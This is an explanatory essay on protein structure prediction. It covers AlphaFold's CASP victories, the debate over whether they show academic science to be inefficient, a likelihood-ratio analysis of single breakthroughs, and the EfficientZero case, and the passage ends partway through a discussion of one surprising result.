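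## The case of protein structure prediction

In December 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, took first place in the hardest category of a protein structure prediction contest that academic groups had dominated since 1994. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard Medical School who had also entered, wrote in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the result was a serious indictment of academic science. Two years later DeepMind won again by a much wider margin. The contest is good evidence of who was first, but AlQuraishi's claim about efficiency is harder to judge because it depends on what academic groups already knew and on what DeepMind spent.

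### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in the laboratory can take years. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the order.

CASP, a contest held every two years, tests this ability on proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Laboratories that have just measured a structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino acid sequence. Entrants have three weeks to submit a predicted shape, or 72 hours if their software runs without human help. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing which group sent which. In 2018, 98 groups from 21 countries submitted more than 57,000 predictions, according to the organisers'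 summary, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIII* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019).

Some targets resemble a protein whose structure is already known, so entrants can use that structure as a template. The hardest targets, called free modelling targets, have no detectable relative with a known structure.

The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom. A random prediction scores 20 to 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above 75, many atomic details are too. AlQuraishi considers scores above 95 to be within the accuracy of experiments.

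### What academic groups had worked out by 2018

Academic groups supplied the main idea behind both versions of AlphaFold, which is that the way a protein's sequence has evolved gives information about its shape. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation replaces the first with a negatively charged one, the two repel, and the protein may fold badly unless the second also changes. Two positions that tend to change together across hundreds of related sequences are therefore likely to be close together in the folded protein, even if far apart along the chain.

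Two positions can also change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will seem to be linked. For many years only about 20% of the contacts that the best methods predicted at CASP were correct. From about 2011 several academic groups developed statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once and so separated direct links from indirect ones. By CASP12, in 2016, the best group's precision had reached 47%, an increase that Kryshtafovych and colleagues call one of the biggest improvements on any measure at any CASP up to then.

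Deep learning brought the next large gain. In January 2017 Jinbo Xu of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small academic institute, published a method that treated the table of all possible pairs as an image. A deep network with residual connections learned to pick out the real contacts from the whole table's pattern. Synced (2019), an online magazine about AI, reported that many groups then built their own versions of Xu's network. At CASP13 the best precision rose to 70%, and several groups came close.

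Xu also saw that a network could predict the distance between two amino acids, which gives much more information about a protein's shape than whether they touch. According to Synced, Xu proposed this in 2017, developed it in a 2018 paper, and posted a preprint on folding proteins from predicted distances about a month before DeepMind announced its result. AlQuraishi recalls that some researchers expected Xu's method to win.

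### AlphaFold at CASP13

DeepMind's first AlphaFold took the same kind of input as Xu's method and used a similar network. AlQuraishi thought the two groups had independently arrived at the idea of predicting distances. The methods differed in how they used the network's output. Xu's network gave a probability for each possible distance, but the folding software received only the most likely one, while AlphaFold used all the probabilities.

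AlphaFold turned the probabilities into an energy, a number that is low for likely distances and high for unlikely ones. Suppose the network gives one pair of amino acids a 60% chance of being about 6 ångströms apart, a 30% chance of 9 and a 10% chance of 14. Suppose also that, for pairs in general with that many amino acids between them, the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%. The energy of each distance is minus the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

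- 6 ångströms: −ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) = −1.8
- 9 ångströms: −ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = −0.4
- 14 ångströms: −ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7) = +1.9

A protein with 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of amino acids. AlphaFold added up the energies of all the pairs, along with a few standard physical terms, and adjusted the shape step by step to lower the total. DeepMind had started with a more elaborate folding procedure but found halfway through the contest that this simpler one worked just as well.

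The group led by Yang Zhang, a long-established academic competitor, came second in free modelling with a different combination of methods.

| | Zhang | Xu | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method took from the network | Which pairs touch | The most likely distance for each pair | The probability of every distance |
| How it found the shape | Elaborate folding software that also used known structures | Simple folding software | Step-by-step lowering of an energy |

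AlQuraishi measured AlphaFold's advance against the average rise in GDT_TS per contest between CASP10 and CASP12. The Zhang group's result at CASP13 was almost exactly one such step above the best of CASP12, and AlphaFold's was about 1.8 steps above it. Since the contests are two years apart, AlphaFold's lead of about 0.8 steps over the Zhang group equals about 19 months of progress at that rate. AlQuraishi warned readers not to rely too heavily on this estimate, because the rate comes from three contests with different targets. AlphaFold made the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, and the Zhang group was not far behind overall once targets with templates were included.

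According to AlQuraishi, the academic advance at CASP12 was about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's, but it produced few if any headlines. Arithmetic supports the comparison. AlphaFold's gain was 1.8 times the average gain per round over CASP11 and CASP12. Progress was slight at CASP11 and large at CASP12, so if the CASP11 gain was 0.2 times the average, the CASP12 gain must have been 1.8 times the average, the same as AlphaFold's. Academic labs had therefore recently made an advance as large as the one that seemed to show their failure. People saw the two advances differently partly because of DeepMind's publicity, which AlQuraishi thought was good for the field.

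### The charge of structural inefficiency

AlQuraishi notes that dozens of academic groups, with researchers probably numbering in the low hundreds, had worked on protein structure prediction for decades. About ten people at DeepMind, most of them machine learning specialists, beat them all. AlQuraishi wrote that this "surely demonstrates the structural inefficiency of academic science".

One cause was that groups tended to guard their discoveries until CASP announced its results, so the field shared its best ideas only once every two years. Suppose a method needs three insights from three different groups, each building on the last and taking six months to work out. If every group publishes at once, the method is ready after 18 months. If each waits for the next CASP to publish, the second group can start only in month 24 and the third in month 48, so the method is ready after 54 months.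 DeepMind's researchers could share their findings with each other every day.

Secrecy made this worse, because groups had to rediscover what others already knew. Xu's and Zhang's groups had worked independently and largely in secret. Xu had the better predictions and Zhang had the better folding software, and AlQuraishi thought that together they knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Without DeepMind, this combination might have appeared only at CASP14. On that view, DeepMind reached this level about two years before academic groups would have.

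The third cause was a shortage of engineers. Academic groups had almost no well-paid professional programmers, and much of AlphaFold's success probably came from training large networks. AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to its ideas and half to careful engineering of the network, and expected academic groups to catch up on the ideas fairly quickly.

Other academics thought AlQuraishi gave DeepMind too much credit. Yiran Chen of Duke University told Synced that many academics saw no theoretical innovation in the work, only existing techniques applied to a new problem. Another researcher complained that DeepMind's announcement did not mention the academic research behind the work. These objections weaken DeepMind's claim to originality but do little to rebut AlQuraishi, because if the techniques already existed, it is harder to explain why academic groups, who knew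 them best, did not combine them first.

A better objection is that the head count compares a team with a field. If 200 academics worked in 40 groups, the average group had five members, some of them students still learning the subject, so DeepMind's ten full-time researchers were a larger team than most of those they beat. Many of the academics were also working on other parts of the problem, such as improving rough models or estimating how reliable a prediction is, which CASP scores separately from the headline result. DeepMind's team also started from several decades of other people's work, which the head count leaves out. AlQuraishi could reply that dividing 200 people into 40 secretive groups is the inefficiency he had in mind. But in that case the problem is how academics divided the work, and the ratio of ten to 200 greatly exaggerates it.

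The calendar was also less of an obstacle than the argument suggests. Xu published the contact network in January 2017, more than a year before CASP13, and rivals copied it in time for the contest. The idea of predicting distances was public before the results too. Groups held back mostly their latest refinements.

*Bioinformatics* published a peer-reviewed version of the scientific part of AlQuraishi's post as a letter, without his commentary on academic science. That commentary is the informed opinion of a competitor whose own method did badly at CASP13. He described it as a rant.

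### CASP14

Academic groups caught up with the first AlphaFold. By January 2020, David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its collaborators had published trRosetta, which was more accurate than the first AlphaFold and used a smaller network. At CASP14 that autumn, the best academic groups used similar methods, and they had progressed about as much as AlQuraishi had expected two years earlier.

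DeepMind entered a completely rebuilt system, AlphaFold 2. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, according to AlQuraishi's second post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. Only five of the 93 predictions he examined scored below 70. Two were for proteins whose structures were measured by a method that often captures flexible proteins with no single shape. The other three were for parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 did not try to predict.

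The scores were so high that they aroused suspicion. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), written by a group that had supplied one of the targets, recounts an online meeting in August 2020 at which one assessor, Nick Grishin, suggested that the anonymous group 427 had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Easy targets can't explain the result, because the organisers found the CASP14 targets harder than those of earlier contests, and every other group faced the same ones.

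Another measure, the TM-score, shows the size of the gap most clearly. It runs from 0 to 1, and two structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same fold. The table gives average scores from the review *Protein Structure Prediction*.

| | All 87 targets | 23 free-modelling targets |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Baker group | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Feig group | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Zhang group's server | 0.70 | 0.56 |

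The three academic entries scored within 0.04 of one another on the full set of targets, and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.17 above the best of them. AlphaFold 2 also did better on proteins with no known relative than the Zhang server did on the full set.

The predictions were accurate enough to help the people who had measured the structures. *CASP14* (2020), a blog post by a doctoral student in the Oxford Protein Informatics Group, reports that Henning Tidow's group had worked for about two years on the structure of a bacterial membrane protein and solved it within hours of getting DeepMind's model. After the contest, John Moult, the University of Maryland biologist who co-founded CASP, said that AlphaFold had largely solved structure prediction for single protein chains.

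### What changed in AlphaFold 2

The first AlphaFold, like its rivals, reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before passing them to its network. This discards information, such as which sequences are only distant relatives and might mislead the network. AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences themselves as input and uses attention, as language models do, to weight the parts by relevance.

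The network keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for every pair of amino acids. It updates them in turn many times, so its reading of the sequences and its guess about the shape improve each other. Some of these updates involve three amino acids at a time. If A is 3 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A can't be 10 from C, because no triangle has those sides. An earlier method could still predict those three distances and leave the folding software to find a compromise.

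AlphaFold 2 also predicts the positions of the atoms directly. It is end-to-end, meaning that training can adjust every part of the system to make the final structure more accurate. In the first AlphaFold, training improved the predicted distances, and a separate procedure then found the shape. AlphaFold 2 builds the structure in several steps, then feeds the result back into the network for another round.

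Academic researchers had tried some of this before. AlQuraishi had built the first end-to-end model for protein structure in 2018, and John Ingraham and colleagues developed another a few months later. Both models did poorly against other methods, partly because they used much less information from related sequences. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that work directly on atoms in space, and he wrote that the amount of computing they needed had slowed the work. As at CASP13, academic groups had several of the ideas, and DeepMind was the first to make them work together.

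### People, organisation and computing power

AlQuraishi attributed DeepMind's success at CASP14 mainly to the team itself, and argued that a different set of people at DeepMind would probably have had a different result. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence about academic science than he claimed in his first post, because an organisation can't copy another's individual talents. But talented people also choose where to work, and DeepMind could offer them years on the same project at a high salary.

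He next cited DeepMind's organisation. Its researchers had few administrative duties, stayed in the same job for years and worked towards one goal. The AlphaFold 2 abstract listed 18 people as joint first authors, which would do little for the careers of doctoral students.

He also described the weaknesses of such an organisation. It suits problems with a clear question and a score, which protein structure had, but in most of biology the hard part is finding the question. Speed also has a drawback, because if the same progress had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would have published different ideas, some of them useful elsewhere. DeepMind probably tried many approaches, but outsiders would hear only about the one that worked.

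Computing power mattered less than many people at the conference assumed, at least for the final model. DeepMind announced that it had trained AlphaFold 2 for "a few weeks" on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which it compared to 100–200 GPUs. DeepMind's July 2021 paper in *Nature* gives the training time as about 11 days. The 128 cores make up 64 chips, each capable of 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If they ran at 40% of top speed, they performed about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 11 days, roughly a hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Four A100s, the typical academic set-up, would need about ten weeks at the same percentage of top speed. By DeepMind's comparison with GPUs, four would need 9 to 18 months.

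An academic group could have paid for one such run, which *CASP14* estimates would cost between $25,000 and $200,000 on rented hardware. *CASP14* puts the whole project, including experiments and failed versions, at several million dollars. The Baker and Zhang groups said they had trained their CASP14 models on about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. DeepMind therefore had 25 to 50 times as much hardware, and an experiment that took an academic group a month would have taken DeepMind about a day. Testing thirty ideas in a month instead of one may have mattered more than the size of the final model.

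Academic groups could sometimes get machines of this size, as the ProtT5-XXL team did at Oak Ridge. But a public computing grant usually requires a plan, and DeepMind's advantage was that it could try things without one.

### Publicly funded data

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, most of which academic groups had produced with public money. The databases of related sequences and several of the programs that DeepMind used also came from publicly funded projects. *CASP14* estimates that taxpayers had spent several orders of magnitude more on this data and software than DeepMind had on AlphaFold. AlQuraishi added that the structural-genomics programmes had helped make AlphaFold's success possible.

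Any calculation of efficiency depends on whether it includes the cost of the protein structures used as data. Suppose public funders spent $10 billion on the structures and DeepMind spent $100 million on AlphaFold (both figures are invented). DeepMind then seems about a hundred times as efficient if we count only its own spending as it does if we include the data. A fair comparison with academic labs leaves out the cost of the data on both sides, because those labs also had the data for free.

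Universities deserve much of the credit for the fact that the problem could be solved in 2020. But public funding can't explain why DeepMind won, because every group at CASP could use the same publicly funded protein structures.

### The drug companies

In 2018, AlQuraishi criticized the pharmaceutical industry most harshly. Companies such as Novartis and Pfizer had far more employees than all the academic groups together, and protein structures mattered much more to their business than to Google's. Some also had private collections of measured structures that, for certain families of proteins, matched or exceeded the public archive. Yet Google's DeepMind, which had almost no experience in molecular science, made the advance first, and AlQuraishi, who knew the field well, had seen no sign that any drug company had a comparable method.

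If the CASP results are evidence against academic research, they are at least as strong evidence against research in large drug companies. Those companies had managers who could direct staff to a goal, professional scientists, low turnover by academic standards and a great deal of money. They lacked expertise in machine learning and had not decided to take on the problem. The best dividing line is therefore between DeepMind, an unusual laboratory, and its competitors in both universities and companies.

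The drug companies may have had a sensible commercial reason. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that even perfect structures would not soon change drug discovery, because most of the cost comes later, in tests on animals and people. A company that solved the problem would also have found it hard to keep the benefit to itself. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026) describes AlphaFold as a source of prestige but little direct revenue for Google, and says Demis Hassabis's decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside the company. DeepMind entered the contest because it wanted a hard scientific problem with a clear measure of success. Moult told the magazine that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show itself and others whether it had succeeded.

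### How quickly others caught up

DeepMind shared much less at CASP14 than it had at CASP13. In 2018 its two talks gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results, but in 2020 AlQuraishi complained that its talk barely covered its methods. DeepMind published the full method and released the code only in July 2021, more than seven months after the contest.

In June 2021, before DeepMind had published its full method, the Baker group posted RoseTTAFold, a network inspired by the outline that DeepMind had presented. It was clearly better than any academic method at CASP14 and nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. DeepMind later released a trained model but not the code for training one, so AlQuraishi, who had moved to Columbia University, led OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain. The OpenFold team trained its version from scratch and reported in a November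 2022 preprint that it was as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website with restrictions. That November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model of the same type, within days of DeepMind releasing AlphaFold 3's code for academic use.

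| DeepMind result | Later result | Lag | What the later group could work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, December 2018 | trRosetta, January 2020 | 13 months | Two detailed talks and Xu's papers |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 (close, not equal) | 6.5 months | One talk with few details |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, November 2022 | 24 months | From July 2021, the full method and a trained model |
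| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 (close) | 6 months | A published description |

The RoseTTAFold result is the most informative of these. AlQuraishi's forecast implied that academic groups were most of a decade away from AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but one came close in under seven months. His forecast may have been too pessimistic, though he offered a better explanation himself. Until CASP14, nobody knew whether the problem could be solved with the available data or which approach would work. The short lag therefore shows only how fast a strong academic group could follow once both were known.

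OpenFold came out longer after AlphaFold 2 than RoseTTAFold did, but its developers wanted to reproduce AlphaFold 2 exactly and make it possible to study how the network learns, which RoseTTAFold's developers did not attempt. Much of the work was the kind of engineering that AlQuraishi had said academic laboratories lacked, and companies joined a consortium to support OpenFold. OpenFold3, the team's open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, came out in October 2025, according to *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026).

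Another Scientific American article reported that by 2026 several open models, including Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, had come close to fully matching AlphaFold 3. It also described a newer system from Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. AlQuraishi called the system an advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4", but said that outsiders knew nothing of the details. Industry had almost no lead left in public models. Its lead in private models may have grown, but nobody outside the company can measure it.

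### CASP after AlphaFold 2

Academic groups soon returned to the top of the CASP rankings, but largely by building on DeepMind's work. The greatest progress was in predicting how several proteins fit together. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), the overview of CASP16, describes a huge improvement on such complexes between 2020 and 2022 and attributes it directly to AlphaFold's methods. The improvement from 2022 to 2024 was smaller, and part of it may have come from easier targets. Predicted contacts between proteins now typically score about 0.8 out of 1 for how well they match the real ones, which is probably still less accurate than experiments.

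CASP16, in 2024, was the first contest to test AlphaFold 3. Elofsson entered predictions from DeepMind's public website and reported the results in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025). AlphaFold 3 did slightly better on protein complexes than methods based on AlphaFold 2, but the difference disappeared when groups had AlphaFold 2 generate very large numbers of candidate structures and picked the best. On single proteins there was hardly any room for improvement. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, by an academic team, reports average scores on 12 such targets of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2, 83.0 for the AlphaFold 3 website and 83.8 for the team's own copy of AlphaFold 3.

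The latest contest, CASP17, ended with a meeting in Rome in November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the overall scores for single proteins and for protein complexes, according to a report for China's Xinhua news agency (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result, and the team adapted it to one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The report's information came from the supercomputer centre, and it doesn't give the other groups' scores. Still, with this much computing power and a national centre's engineers, the university team looks more like DeepMind in 2020 than like the small groups that AlQuraishi criticised.

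### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. John Jumper, who had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, was moving to Anthropic with two colleagues. Others worked on Google's Gemini models, enzymes or nuclear fusion, or joined Isomorphic Labs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, said that the company had spent nine years organising projects around grand challenges and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds general systems to assist scientists.

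AlQuraishi had admired DeepMind for keeping experienced people on one problem, which it did for about eight years. The company could set a goal and reach it quickly, and it could also stop once the goal no longer suited it. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group had helped to develop the co-evolution methods behind AlphaFold, told Scientific American that she would have done the same.

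Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict these changes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. Moult doubted that the break-up would seriously affect AlphaFold's usefulness, because other people were now doing the work. DeepMind's public database of more than 200 million predicted structures is still online.

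## What a single missed breakthrough can show

AlQuraishi treated AlphaFold's 2018 victory as proof that academic science is inefficient. The more likely DeepMind was to win even if academic groups were just as efficient, the weaker that evidence is.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one does so half the time, so heads on the first toss gives a ratio of 2. Ten heads in a row give a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

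We update a belief by multiplying its previous odds by the ratio. Someone who thought the two coins equally likely would, after seeing one head, give odds of 2 to 1 for the two-headed coin, a probability of 67%. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 99 would move only to 2 to 99. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and statisticians often call a ratio of about 10 strong evidence.

The observation is that a company reached a breakthrough first. The two hypotheses are that academic groups are as efficient as companies, and that they are less efficient by some stated amount.

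### A race between two sectors

A lottery is a simple model of a research race. Each unit of input, such as a researcher or a GPU, buys tickets, and efficiency is the number of tickets per unit. Let r be industry's input relative to academia's, and e academia's efficiency relative to industry's. For every r tickets that industry holds, academia holds e, so:

chance that industry is first = r ÷ (r + e)

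The same formula follows if each side has a fixed chance of success every week, in proportion to its input and efficiency.

Suppose industry has ten times academia's input. If the two are equally efficient, industry makes a given breakthrough first with probability 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. If academia is half as efficient, that probability is 10 ÷ 10.5, or 95%. The likelihood ratio of one industry win is 0.952 ÷ 0.909, or about 1.05. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore raise the chance that academia is half as efficient from 50% to 51%. It would take 50 industry wins in a row to reach a ratio of 10.

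A single missed breakthrough is weak evidence even for the extreme hypothesis that academic groups can never succeed. Under that hypothesis, industry would win 100% of the time instead of 91%, a ratio of 1.1.

In this race, an academic win is much more informative than an industry win. Its probability is 9.1% if the sectors are equally efficient and 4.8% if academia is half as efficient, so it favours equal efficiency by 1.9 to 1. It takes about 14 industry wins to offset that evidence.

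### The verdict depends on the input

AlphaFold looks quite different when the input is researchers. About ten people at DeepMind beat perhaps 200 academics, so r is 0.05. DeepMind would win 5% of the time if the two sides were equally efficient and 33% of the time if academics were a tenth as efficient. The likelihood ratio is 7, so if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that academics were a tenth as efficient would rise to 88%.

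The table repeats the calculation with other inputs. The second row assumes 40 academic groups with four GPUs each, against DeepMind's 100–200 GPUs. The third row compares DeepMind's ten people with one average group of five. The GPU figures come from AlphaFold 2 and the head counts from the first AlphaFold, so the rows are only illustrative.

| Input counted | Industry's input relative to academia's | Chance industry wins if equally efficient | Chance if academia is a tenth as efficient | Likelihood ratio |
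|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, whole field | 0.05 | 5% | 33% | 7.0 |
| GPUs, whole field | 1 | 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| Researchers, one rival group | 2 | 67% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Any input of which industry has ten times as much | 10 | 91% | 99% | 1.1 |

The third row is the least useful, because DeepMind had to beat every group, not just an average one. The first two are both reasonable, but the first tests whether academics achieved less per person and the second whether they achieved less per GPU. The ratio of 7 could arise because each academic had less hardware than each DeepMind researcher. The head count would then be good evidence that academics achieved less per person, but it wouldn't show that universities organise research badly.

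### Weak points of the model

In the lottery model, doubling the input doubles the number of tickets, but a team's second hundred GPUs probably add less than its first hundred. If the number of tickets grows only with the square root of input, the ratio for a tenfold advantage rises from 1.05 to 1.14, and the ratio for 10 researchers against 200 falls from 7 to 3.8. The two conclusions are then closer but still differ.

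Some results also need a minimum amount of input. If a model takes 10,000 GPUs to train and no university has that many, industry will train it first however efficient universities are. The win then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is no evidence about efficiency.

It is also hard to say who was competing. If only 50 of the 200 academics were trying to solve the whole problem, r is 0.2 and the ratio falls from 7 to 4.

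The model treats academia and industry as separate, but DeepMind built on academic work about how proteins evolve, so some of academia's input raised DeepMind's chances of success. Repeated wins may not be independent either. If one advantage, such as access to large clusters, decided all 50 industry wins, they would amount to far fewer than 50 pieces of evidence.

### Cases that people hear about

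People discuss AlphaFold because a company won. If they discuss every company win and ignore every academic one, all the cases they discuss will be company wins, whichever kind of lab is more efficient. Such a case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it isn't evidence for either side.

Partial neglect has a smaller effect. The table shows how the results for the race of 10 researchers against 200 change with how likely people are to discuss an academic win compared with a company win.

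| Chance of discussing an academic win, relative to a company win | Share of discussed cases that companies won, if equally efficient | Share if academia is a tenth as efficient | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 33% | 7.0 |
| One in 10 | 33% | 83% | 2.5 |
| One in 100 | 83% | 98% | 1.2 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Protein structure prediction shows this happening within one field. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* notes that the academic advance two years before AlphaFold was about as large but made few headlines. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, describes a decade without much progress before AlphaFold in the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), and credits AlphaFold with being the first to use advanced machine learning as a main component. AlQuraishi agrees that the field stagnated for a long time but dates the end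 of the stagnation to the two contests before DeepMind entered. Xu's deep network also came before AlphaFold.

To interpret a single breakthrough, we need to know how many problems both sectors were working on. Suppose a company set 10 people against 200 academics on each of 20 separate problems and won exactly one. The probability of that result is about 38% if the sectors are equally efficient, and 0.3% if academia is a tenth as efficient, because the company should then have won six or seven. Taken together, the 20 results would favour equal efficiency by about 125 to 1, even though the one victory alone seemed to favour academic inefficiency by 7 to 1.

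Companies also choose which problems to compete on. Hassabis lists three features that make a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure to optimise, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction had all three, with an estimated 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein. A company that picks such problems will win more often than one that picks at random, whether or not academics are efficient.

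That choice limits how much a win can prove. The 5% in the head-count calculation is based on assuming that DeepMind's researchers were no better suited to the problem than anyone else's, but DeepMind is unlikely to have entered a race it thought it had only a 5% chance of winning. If it enters only when it has at least an even chance, and judges its chances well, then it wins at least 50% of the time even against equally efficient academics. A win can't be more than 100% probable under any hypothesis, so the ratio can't exceed 2.

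Clear scores also make company wins easier to notice. When a university group discovers a new problem or explains an old result, it usually hasn't won a contest, so nobody counts the work as a loss for the companies that missed it.

### What the size of a leap adds

The length of the winner's lead is also evidence of how efficient each side is. In the lottery model, the lead is the time the other side would still have needed. Suppose academic groups would have needed four more years on average if they were as efficient as industry, and eight if they were half as efficient (both figures are invented). A lead of about six months is then nearly twice as probable if they are equally efficient as if they are half as efficient. A lead of five and a half years is equally probable either way, and a lead of 12 years is 2.2 times as probable if they are half as efficient.

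A short lead for industry can therefore count in academia's favour. AlQuraishi estimated that DeepMind was about 19 months ahead in 2018, while his forecasts implied that AlphaFold 2 arrived most of a decade early. AlphaFold 2 is much better evidence of a real difference between DeepMind and its rivals. RoseTTAFold followed within seven months, but its developers had DeepMind's outline to work from.

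A large leap may reflect a one-time event rather than a lasting difference in efficiency. AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that DeepMind's entry into the field was such an event, and that its engineering might not produce the same gain again. That explanation turned out to be wrong, since DeepMind made a bigger leap at the next contest, but it is reasonable to consider after any first win. A large leap is also weaker evidence in a field where all kinds of teams occasionally make them.

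### EfficientZero

An academic team made a large advance using a method from DeepMind. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a program that learns to play video games with very little practice. Its five authors listed addresses at Tsinghua University, Berkeley and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and none listed a company. They acknowledged funding from China's Ministry of Science and Technology.

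DeepMind had made its name with programs that learned Atari games, but they needed a lot of practice. Its DQN program played 200 million frames of each game, about 925 hours. Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Scores are converted to percentages, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a person who has also had about two hours to learn the game. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, the person 30.5 and EfficientZero 414.1, so EfficientZero's percentage is (414.1 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7), or 1,432%.

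| | Practice per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (DeepMind) | 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| MuZero (DeepMind's method, run by Ye and colleagues) | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| SPR (previous best) | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |

EfficientZero's mean score was 2.8 times SPR's, and its median was 2.6 times as high. No earlier program had beaten the human scores with so little practice. The mean exaggerates the lead somewhat, because Breakout alone supplies 28% of the total. Without Breakout, the mean would be 145%. EfficientZero beat the human score on 14 of the 26 games, but SPR did better than EfficientZero on nine.

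Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero from MuZero, which learns a model of how a game works and uses it to test possible moves before choosing one. They made three changes:

- MuZero learns its model of the game only from rewards and from its own estimates of good moves and positions. Two hours of play gives few of these signals. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted after each move with the state that followed, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.
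- EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong it is easy to see that a paddle that isn't moving will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.
- Old practice games reflect the choices of a weaker player, so EfficientZero uses fewer steps from them and repeats the search from there with its current network.

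The first change mattered most. Removing it lowered the median from 109% to 34%, below SPR's. Removing only the second lowered it to 55%, and removing only the third lowered it to 84%.

Training took about seven hours per game on four GPUs, the typical academic set-up. Three runs on all 26 games would take a little over three weeks. The work therefore didn't need a company's hardware, and DeepMind could have done it any time after developing MuZero. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes called the first change super obvious and wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it.

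By the reasoning people apply to AlphaFold, EfficientZero's win would be an indictment of company research. In the race model with a tenfold industry advantage, academia has a 9% chance of winning if the sectors are equally efficient and a 17% chance if academia is twice as efficient, so a win is 1.8 times as likely in the second case. But the same cautions apply. EfficientZero is in this comparison because academics won, the benchmark rewards doing well with little data, and DeepMind may not have been trying. Its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, 2024), beat DreamerV3, a leading general method, on 50 of 66 tasks, so the first result was at least not a fluke.

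### Whether one result can refute a view

In online chats from November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI progress is steady. Christiano, who had worked on preference training at OpenAI, expected gradual progress wherever many people are working hard. Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected sudden jumps to be more common. They were not comparing universities with companies, but in arguing about EfficientZero they had to decide how much one surprising result can count against a general claim.

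Yudkowsky thought that EfficientZero, if the reported figures were right, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. He considered learning games by planning with a learned model the central approach to general AI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. He also thought the leap was better measured by how much more practice the previous best method would need to do as well than by the test score. He cited an estimate by the writer Gwern that MuZero would need about four times as much.

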